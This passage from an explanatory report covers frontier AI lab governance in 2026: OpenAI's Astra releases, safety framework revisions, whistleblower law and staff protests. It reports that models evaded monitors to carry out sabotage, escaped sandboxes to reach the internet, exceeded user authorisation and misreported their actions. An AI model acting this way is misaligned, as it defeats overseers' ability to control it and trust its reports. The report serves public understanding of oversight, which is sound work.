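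This may have satisfied the rule, because OpenAI set out stronger controls at the same time. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after the finding. It was setting the standard for a dangerous model while developing one. A standard written in advance would have been harder to adjust to the launch schedule.

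OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. It prioritized safety research when moving work to the new, more secure systems. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of these measures.

Safety review was not the only reason for the pause. OpenAI's announcement gave two reasons for the wider slowdown: the Hugging Face intrusion and the evidence about Astra. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It is hard to know whether the test results alone would have led to such a costly decision.

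OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the finding, and confirmed that it met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes extra protection against misuse and wider monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected by OpenAI's internal monitors.

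Outside tests also gave mixed results. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to attempt unauthorised attacks through the software its targets relied on. The tests were simulations and harmed no real systems. Safety review clearly changed the conditions under which OpenAI released Astra. Whether those conditions were strict enough depends partly on how far to trust monitors that the model could sometimes evade.

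Another escape followed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to have no internet access used a network flaw to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, despite OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

Part of the delay may have been technical. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without each research project needing its own off switch, but someone still has to give the order. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to its November account.

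OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a review can stop a launch, because this model was not involved in the September escape. In tests, it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately. Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI later confirmed the decision.

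Jain said that making the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, had also made it more willing to continue without permission. OpenAI lost its planned October launch of the model, which was meant for both ChatGPT and Codex. The news also came out the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have attracted the most attention. The company hasn't published an estimate of the lost revenue.

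Commercial interests may have made the decision easier. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so here a safer model was also a better product. Hacking ability is harder to give up, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with that ability, relying on safeguards to contain it. A harder test of the company's review process would be a model that customers love and that has no embarrassing flaws, but whose safeguards reviewers consider inadequate.

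OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny that autumn, so a bad launch would have done it more damage. In November, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents involving a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, but Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team, also criticized the company's haste. OpenAI's pauses show that its leaders were willing to accept delays of days or weeks at a time when ignoring a warning would have been unusually damaging.

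Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks for reasons it said were unrelated to any security incident, according to press coverage of an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on AI capabilities. If that is right, it is a better sign than a pause after an accident, because Anthropic acted before anything forced it to.

### When the rules themselves change

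A company can follow its safety framework fully and still become less cautious by revising it. The most debated example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't implement the required safeguards. The new one separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves some of the most demanding safeguards into the second category. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances, and a public plan for improving safety.

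Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slow to act. A single company couldn't achieve without help some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

The argument about competitors is serious, but the one about unclear tests is weaker, because not knowing whether a model is dangerous could equally be a reason to wait. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on openness in an early draft, but told TIME that without firm thresholds, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that it can still slow down without the old promise, but outsiders have less basis for predicting when it will.

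Some frameworks also allow a company to relax its rules because of what a rival does. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

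The reasoning works best for misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing to provide it. The reasoning works badly for accidents, because each model can escape control separately. If two companies each run a 5% chance of a disastrous escape and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, so a company that launches because its rival did nearly doubles the risk.

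The requirement to remain safer than the rival also gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. The clause could let OpenAI drop to 4 and still be the more careful company. If all its competitors had the same clause, the least careful developer could pull the whole industry down almost to its own level. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

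OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework also removed persuasion from the list of severe risks and left it to ordinary product rules. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake as models became more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation thought the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearer and praised its attention to models that act against their developers' wishes. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

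Legal requirements have since restored part of the old scope. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework, written to comply with European and Californian rules, covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the European Union's code of practice. The new framework's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is also far lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI can still weaken the new framework, but it must present important changes to a board committee and publish its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can check them.

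## What can employees do when they see a danger, and what protects them?

An employee who thinks a safety review reached the wrong answer can tell a manager, use an internal hotline, write to the board, contact a regulator, speak publicly or resign. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation. An employer retaliates when it punishes someone for such a report, for example by dismissing or demoting them. The options outside the company usually put more pressure on it but leave the employee worse off.

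### Objecting inside the company

It makes sense for employees to raise a concern with their manager first, because many worries turn out to be misunderstandings and a manager can sometimes fix a problem the same afternoon. But the manager may be responsible for the schedule that the concern would disrupt. Going higher doesn't always help. The two OpenAI employees who warned top executives about unmonitored tests were told that testing had to keep up with the release dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at the company, suggested to Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, he said that Altman claimed to agree but that very little changed.

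An employee who complains to a manager is probably more likely to get a poor performance rating or a reputation for being difficult than to be fired. Those penalties are milder but harder to trace to the complaint.

A hotline lets employees raise a concern without going through their manager. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most capable AI models, requires large developers to give staff who work on severe risks a way to report anonymously. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. It must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those the report accuses.

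OpenAI's agents were getting past their restrictions for 64 days between the first warning and the final shutdown. With quarterly reporting, a report filed on the first day might not have reached the directors until after the shutdown. Anonymity can also offer little protection when few people know about a problem. If a report describes a flaw that only four people knew about, a manager who guesses at random has a one in four chance of identifying the author. xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, so anonymity would have given them almost no protection.

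The board can overrule the chief executive, and at OpenAI it can reverse a launch decision. An employee who convinces the directors may achieve more than one who convinces any manager. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from executives, who can answer the complaint at length after the employee has left. Going to the board also means bypassing every manager. And a board that sides with the employee still needs staff who will carry out its decision. OpenAI's board lacked that support in November 2023.

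### Going outside, or leaving

Regulators can demand documents that journalists cannot obtain. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of their recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An insider can tell an agency which records to ask for. California's emergency services office must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public (Sidley, *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*).

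An investigation may take years, though, and the agency may have no power to stop a launch. The company may also guess who tipped off the agency, and a right to report doesn't by itself protect that employee's job.

Going public works faster. OpenAI abandoned its exit agreements soon after press coverage began. But an employee who talks to a reporter may breach a confidentiality agreement, and most American whistleblower laws protect reports to officials and managers but give little or no protection for reports to the press. Publicity can also do harm, because a detailed account of how agents escaped a test would help anyone who wanted to repeat the escape.

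Resigning is the most convincing way for employees to show that their concern is sincere, especially when they give up money to do it, as Jacob Coxon did. But they then lose access to information and any say in later decisions, and the company may replace them with someone who worries less. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but how freely depends on what they signed when they left.

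All of these choices put an employee's career at risk. In the 30 case studies of whistleblowers mentioned earlier, speaking up damaged people's prospects about half the time. Cases famous enough to study may have turned out worse than average, because there is little record of reports that a company quietly acts on.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbade them to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning it, as the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox.

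Kokotajlo resigned that spring and refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). By his own account, this was at least 85% of his family's wealth. After Piper's reporting, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and contained similar powers over equity.

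Altman also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. If a departing engineer has $2 million in vested shares and thinks there is a 20% chance that the company would cancel them, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $400,000. Signing costs nothing immediately, and most people leaving a job don't plan to criticize their employer publicly. The secrecy clause then kept outsiders from learning why former employees said so little.

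In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had included non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Parts of the agreements may also have been illegal. Anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements failed to exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up any reward for whistleblowing (Luskin, 2025, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

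### The right to warn

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies had only weak obligations to tell governments about risks and none to tell the public, which left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection, because it mostly covers reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared didn't involve any.

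The letter made four demands:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- They should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and with regulators.
- They should support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed.

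Companies have made the most progress on non-disparagement clauses. In addition to OpenAI's changes, Anthropic promised in the 2024 version of its safety framework not to use such clauses in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI has also published a policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires leads only to the company's management and directors, whereas the letter called for one that also reached regulators.

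The demand about going public has made the least progress. A company can promise not to punish criticism and still dismiss a critic for revealing confidential information, and the two reasons can be hard to separate when the criticism concerns an unreleased model. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised this difficulty.

The letter's demands don't depend on whether Kokotajlo, one of its signatories, was right to put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity at 70%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had dismissed people with such fears as "doomers" with a distorted view of reality. But if Kokotajlo is wrong, other experts can answer him more easily when he is free to give his reasons.

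### The dispute over sexual content in ChatGPT

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, saying OpenAI should treat adults like adults. A senior safety executive at the company opposed the plan and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of her objections, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's summary of the Wall Street Journal's story. No court has ruled on who is right.

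Cases like this are hard to resolve because they depend on why the person was dismissed, and the company holds most of the records. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation. Someone who argues hard against a popular launch makes enemies, and one of them might make a false complaint, or an honest one that managers would have handled more gently if she hadn't objected. But the company might also have dismissed her for the same conduct if she had supported the launch.

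Outsiders can infer little even from a pattern of dismissals. Suppose a company dismisses 4% of its staff each year for ordinary reasons, and 50 employees object to a launch. Two of them would probably lose their jobs anyway. If the company also dismisses two in retaliation, each of the four has an even chance of having been dismissed for objecting, so none can show on these figures alone that retaliation is more likely than not. The total doesn't prove retaliation either, because chance alone would produce four or more dismissals about one time in seven.

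Some laws help the employee by shifting the burden of proof. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that the protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This could change the outcome for all four in the example.

SB 53 would probably not have helped the OpenAI executive, because allowing erotica doesn't threaten the kind of catastrophe the law covers. California's older whistleblower law might have, but only if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children. Coworkers deciding whether to object to the next product could see how limited these protections were. Sayidali and colleagues argue that everyone who still works at the company also learns from how hard retaliation is to prove.

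### The law in December 2026

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead protected workers in particular industries. The National Whistleblower Center's *Prompting Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out that nuclear and airline safety staff have protections that AI staff lack.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report a breach of any local, state or federal law to a government agency or within the company. It also bans company policies that prevent whistleblowing, as LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) explains. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who reports a crime is reasonably well protected, at least on paper. The newer laws and proposals mainly address dangers that may be legal.

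| | Who | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | All employees for breaches of the Act; only risk staff for other dangers | Breaches, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | Managers, colleagues who can fix the problem, state attorney general, federal authorities | Damages, court orders, lawyers' fees; state penalties of up to $1 million |
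| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Breaches of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| EU, whistleblower directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the AI Office, sometimes the public | Set by each country; employer must justify the dismissal |
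| Federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

SB 53 has two levels of protection, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The Act protects any employee who reports a breach of it, but only a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. LawAI considers this definition ambiguous. A member of a safety team surely qualifies, but a data centre engineer who discovers the same danger may not.

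The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. There must be a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack with little human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

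When legal protection depends on the size of the possible disaster, it can exclude the employee who reports the greater expected damage. Suppose one tester sees a 30% chance of an accident costing $500 million, and another sees a 2% chance of one costing $2 billion. The expected damage is $150 million in the first case and $40 million in the second. SB 53 could protect only the second tester, and only if a court considered a 2% risk material.

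New York has no such threshold. Its general labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, unless there is an emergency or they expect the employer to destroy evidence or do nothing.

The European Union extended its 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. If an employee reports a breach and then loses their job, the law presumes the dismissal was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has run a reporting channel since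 November 2025. Employees can use it to report anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can send questions back to them.

### The federal bill

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in the table, US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, argued that technology companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators or the public do, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

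An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The bill would also forbid contracts that waive these rights or force disputes into arbitration, out of public view. Had the bill been law, an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not have stopped a former employee from talking to Congress about a serious danger.

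The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that the bill has support from both parties and from 22 organisations that wrote to the responsible Senate committee. It still hasn't passed. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate but fails if a single senator objects. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) listed it as still pending in November.

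Two weeks earlier, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a bill requiring an emergency off switch for advanced AI (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first. Broader talks on a bipartisan safety bill had also stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

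In June, Grassley and Coons had already proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill on 1 December, and much of the argument over its AI provisions concerned chip exports to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

A different federal law could weaken the protections employees have now. Whether employees gain or lose may depend on which state rules the law leaves in place. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft safety bill that would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would change the wording. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would also replace state rules on frontier safety, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this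 Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its Democratic co-author has since been rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict.

### A tester who fears an escape

Suppose a tester at a frontier developer is preparing to measure how well a new model can hack. The test environment is meant to be sealed, but the tester finds a route from it to the internet. The tester fears that the model could escape and attack other companies, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The manager thinks this is unlikely and wants the results by Friday, and no law forbids running the test.

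In California, the older whistleblower law doesn't apply, because there is no violation to report. SB 53 probably covers the tester, because the job involves assessing severe risks, and the dangers it lists include a model evading its developer's control. But an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody died, would fall well short of the law's threshold for harm, so the tester would need reasonable grounds to fear something far worse. A court would decide whether those grounds were good enough only after the tester had spoken up and possibly lost the job.

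SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If this company had promised in its framework to run dangerous tests only in isolation, ignoring the gap might break the law after all, and any employee could then report it. A vague framework therefore makes violations harder to show, for whistleblowers as well as regulators.

A tester in New York would have a simpler case. An escaped model that might attack a hospital is plausibly a substantial danger to public safety, whatever the number of victims. But if the likely target were a company's source code, the employer could argue that data theft doesn't threaten anyone's health or safety.

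In the EU, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so the tester could argue that leaving the gap open breaches that duty. But the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the company would surely point this out. A tester in San Francisco could use the AI Office's channel, but could hardly expect a European court to give them their job back.

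The federal bill fits this case best. It covers any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, which describes the manager's answer fairly well. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that, without such a law, nobody can be sure the tester would be protected. The bill's separate provision on security lapses concerns people stealing AI technology and would apply less naturally to a model that leaves by itself.

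The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, also protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, which can include misleading investors. If a listed developer had told shareholders that it isolated all its dangerous tests, a tester who knew of an exception might reasonably report that statement as misleading. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in November.

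Winning a case might still leave the tester much poorer. Under the federal bill, an engineer who earned $400,000 a year and spent a year out of work would get $800,000 in back pay, plus interest. But if Anthropic's unvested options at the end of June had been divided equally among its staff, each employee would have had about $9 million worth. The bill doesn't mention shares. A court could include them in the damages, and reinstatement might restart the vesting, but an employee deciding whether to speak up couldn't count on either.

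### Do hotlines work?

The best evidence on hotlines comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, uses records of more than a million internal reports from NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines for other businesses. American public companies where employees' use of these systems was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements.

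A busy hotline is therefore a better sign than a quiet one, because managers who hear about problems early can fix them before they end up in court. Stubben and Welch tried to allow for other differences between companies, but it may still be that well-run companies simply have both more trusting employees and fewer lawsuits.

Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, theft or false expenses, which a company usually wants to stop. To act on a report that a valuable model is unsafe, the company would have to give something up, so the results probably overstate what a hotline can do against a launch. They apply better to problems like the gap in the test environment, which a company can close without giving up much. A frontier developer could publish how many safety reports it receives each year and how many led to a change, without revealing their contents.

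### Should governments pay whistleblowers?

The United States pays whistleblowers in some fields. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Luskin reports that whistleblower tips accounted for around 70%, or nearly $53 billion, of the civil fraud money the government recovered from 1987 to 2023. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million for tips about securities violations.

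The recoveries show that insiders have valuable information, but some of them might have come forward without a reward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

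The rewards have to compensate for damage to employees' careers. In the same study, 82% of the employees whom the public could identify by name said their employer had dismissed them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their duties.

Financial rewards seem to draw out credible reports, though critics worry that they attract false ones. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested this in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using American court rulings that made rewards easier or harder to win in some parts of the country. Where rewards became easier to win, people filed more lawsuits, the government investigated for longer, and a larger share of the suits ended in settlements. That share should have fallen if the extra suits had been mostly frivolous.

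A reward scheme copied from finance would pay AI whistleblowers very little. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a reward of 10% to 30% would be at most $100,000 to $300,000 per violation, which is small next to $9 million in unvested options. A warning that prevents an accident may lead to no penalty, and therefore no reward. Paying a share of the penalty could also tempt someone to wait until the damage is greater. A fixed payment for a warning that investigators confirm would avoid both problems, but someone would have to judge how serious the averted disaster might have been. The federal bill contains no rewards.

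### The case against more whistleblowing

If an employee wrongly reports that a model is about to escape, the company may lose weeks of training, and officials may spend time on it that they needed for a real danger. The laws account for false alarms by protecting employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they are wrong, but not those who invent a danger. Employees may still disagree honestly about what is reasonable, since even safety researchers at the same company give very different estimates of the risk.

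The companies worry more about leaks, with some reason. A report about a dangerous capability may explain how to obtain it, and a report about weak security may describe the weakness. To address this, SB 53 limits who receives reports and what happens to them afterward. According to Counsel Stack, employee reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials who pass them to other agencies must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. These safeguards don't help when an employee goes straight to the press, so companies have a reason to offer an official channel that employees trust.

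Trust among colleagues can suffer too. If managers expect every document to reach a regulator, they may put less in writing and invite fewer people to meetings. The people who most need to know about a danger might then hear of it late. Researchers may also stop thinking aloud about frightening possibilities. Cash rewards for reporting could make this worse by giving colleagues a reason to profit from one another's mistakes.

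This objection is somewhat convincing against rewards, but less so against protection from retaliation. OpenAI's leaders didn't hear about the agents' message board in 2026, even though no whistleblower law was discouraging people from sharing information. Some evidence also suggests that employees don't rush to outsiders. The SEC has reported that about 80% of the employees who won its awards had first raised their concerns internally, or knew that their managers were aware of the problem. That figure includes only people whose tips succeeded, so less scrupulous informants may behave differently.

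### Staff acting together in autumn 2026

A company can dismiss one critic more easily than a thousand. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. Even Amodei signed it, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, so signing was fairly safe for his employees.

Many staff kept sharper criticisms to private group chats. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public". The message appears in a New York Times report, carried by The Irish Times, that draws on interviews with a dozen employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

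Other employees then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried "that AI will kill us all". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, called this "a bit of a dam break" after years in which people had feared seeming too alarmist.

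A 1978 model of collective behaviour by the sociologist Mark Granovetter can explain why employees who share a worry sometimes stay silent and sometimes speak out together. Suppose ten researchers share the same worry. One will speak out alone, another will speak if one person already has, another if two have, and so on up to nine. Once the boldest speaks, all ten eventually do. Now suppose the researcher who was waiting for one person decides to wait for two. The boldest speaks and nobody follows, although the group's opinions have barely changed. A long silence is therefore poor evidence that employees are content, and a sudden wave of protest doesn't show that they have all just changed their minds.

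The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to strengthen safeguards and help workers together "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition that September, two days after Coxon's resignation. She encouraged people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

Employees who train frontier models have leverage because of their skills. A company can't replace them in a month, and most of them could quickly find work at a rival. If a large group of them agreed in advance to refuse work on any model that breached the company's own safety framework, executives would have to plan for that refusal. But they disagree about how dangerous the models are, so a group large enough to influence executives may be able to agree only on modest demands.

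The companies did change course that month. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and promised to give outside evaluators access from within Anthropic. Altman agreed the same day to match this. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September that included outside auditors and an independent committee to review their findings.

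It is unclear how much of this the staff caused. Six employees told The New York Times that workers were urging executives to pause, and Altman discussed slowing down at a staff meeting that week. The speed of Amodei's response also suggests that the protest mattered, although he may have started his 3,800-word essay before it. But the companies were disclosing new break-ins by their agents throughout the month, and OpenAI's training pause followed one of them. These incidents had already given executives reason to act, and public protest probably made it easier for them to do so.

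The protests had less effect on Congress. Members of both parties called for investigations, but the House recessed from mid-September until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). After the elections, House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, and Democrats said they would examine how companies disclose safety incidents, but neither step protects employees who speak up now.

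The National Labor Relations Act protects American employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. But it excludes supervisors, and a campaign about danger to humanity may not count as a dispute over working conditions. For now, their numbers and the willingness of rival companies to hire them probably protect the researchers who spoke out in September more than the law does.

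## Which changes to rewards would make risky choices less attractive?

Legal protection makes it safer for employees to object, but it does not change the rewards for building and launching. A company can change those rewards through pay and promotion. Laws, insurance and agreements between companies can change what the company itself gains from taking risks. AI developers have published little about experiments with how they pay their employees, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

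### Less pay for output, or more for safety

In the two-task model, the engineer who cares about safety (m = 1) does no safety work, because capability work competes with it (g = 0.5) and earns a reward of 2. Halving the reward for capability work would raise safety work from 0 to 0.67, and so would adding a reward of 0.5 for each unit of safety work. But halving the capability reward cuts capability work from 2 to 0.67, while the safety reward lowers it only to 1.67, so most companies would rather reward safety.

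A safety reward causes trouble when it depends on a score that people can fake. Suppose the engineer can pad the score with tests the model is sure to pass, and an hour of padding raises it four times as much as an hour of real safety work. An hour of real work is worth 1.5 to the engineer, 1 from conscience and 0.5 from the reward. An hour of padding is worth 2 (four times the 0.5 reward), so the engineer pads.

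| Company's choice | Capability work | Real safety work | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Halve the capability reward | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Add a safety reward of 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Add the same reward, but padding is possible | 1.33 | 0 | 5.33 |

In the last row, the company gives up a third of its capability work and gets no extra safety, but it sees a safety score eight times as high as the honest one.

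Let s be the reward for a higher safety score and m be how much an employee cares about safety itself. The employee gains more from padding the score than from real safety work when padding raises the score more than 1 + m/s times as fast. If m is 1, that threshold is 3 when s is 0.5 and 1.5 when s is 2. A large safety bonus is therefore more likely to encourage cheating than a small one, and employees who care less about safety will start cheating at a lower threshold.

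Reducing the bonuses for output avoids this problem because it doesn't require measuring safety. Meta, for example, could lower the 300% bonus multiplier for its top performers. The main objection is that the most productive engineers might leave for a company that still pays for output, and rivals have made nine-figure offers to such people.

### Credit for stopping a launch

When deciding on promotions, a company could also count a well-founded decision to delay a launch as an achievement, just as it counts a launch. But if it gave credit for every delay, employees would look for reasons to delay.

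A promotion panel could judge the quality of a reviewer's decision by what they knew, what they tested and how quickly they settled the question. Careful work would then earn a reviewer as much credit for clearing a model as for stopping it. This relies on the panel's judgement, so it would help if the panel included people who aren't responsible for launches.

Google has used a more mechanical method to prevent outages, which its engineers describe in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A team that promises to keep a service running 99.9% of the time can have about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. If it uses up this "error budget", it stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. Developers who want to release features therefore have their own reason to prevent failures.

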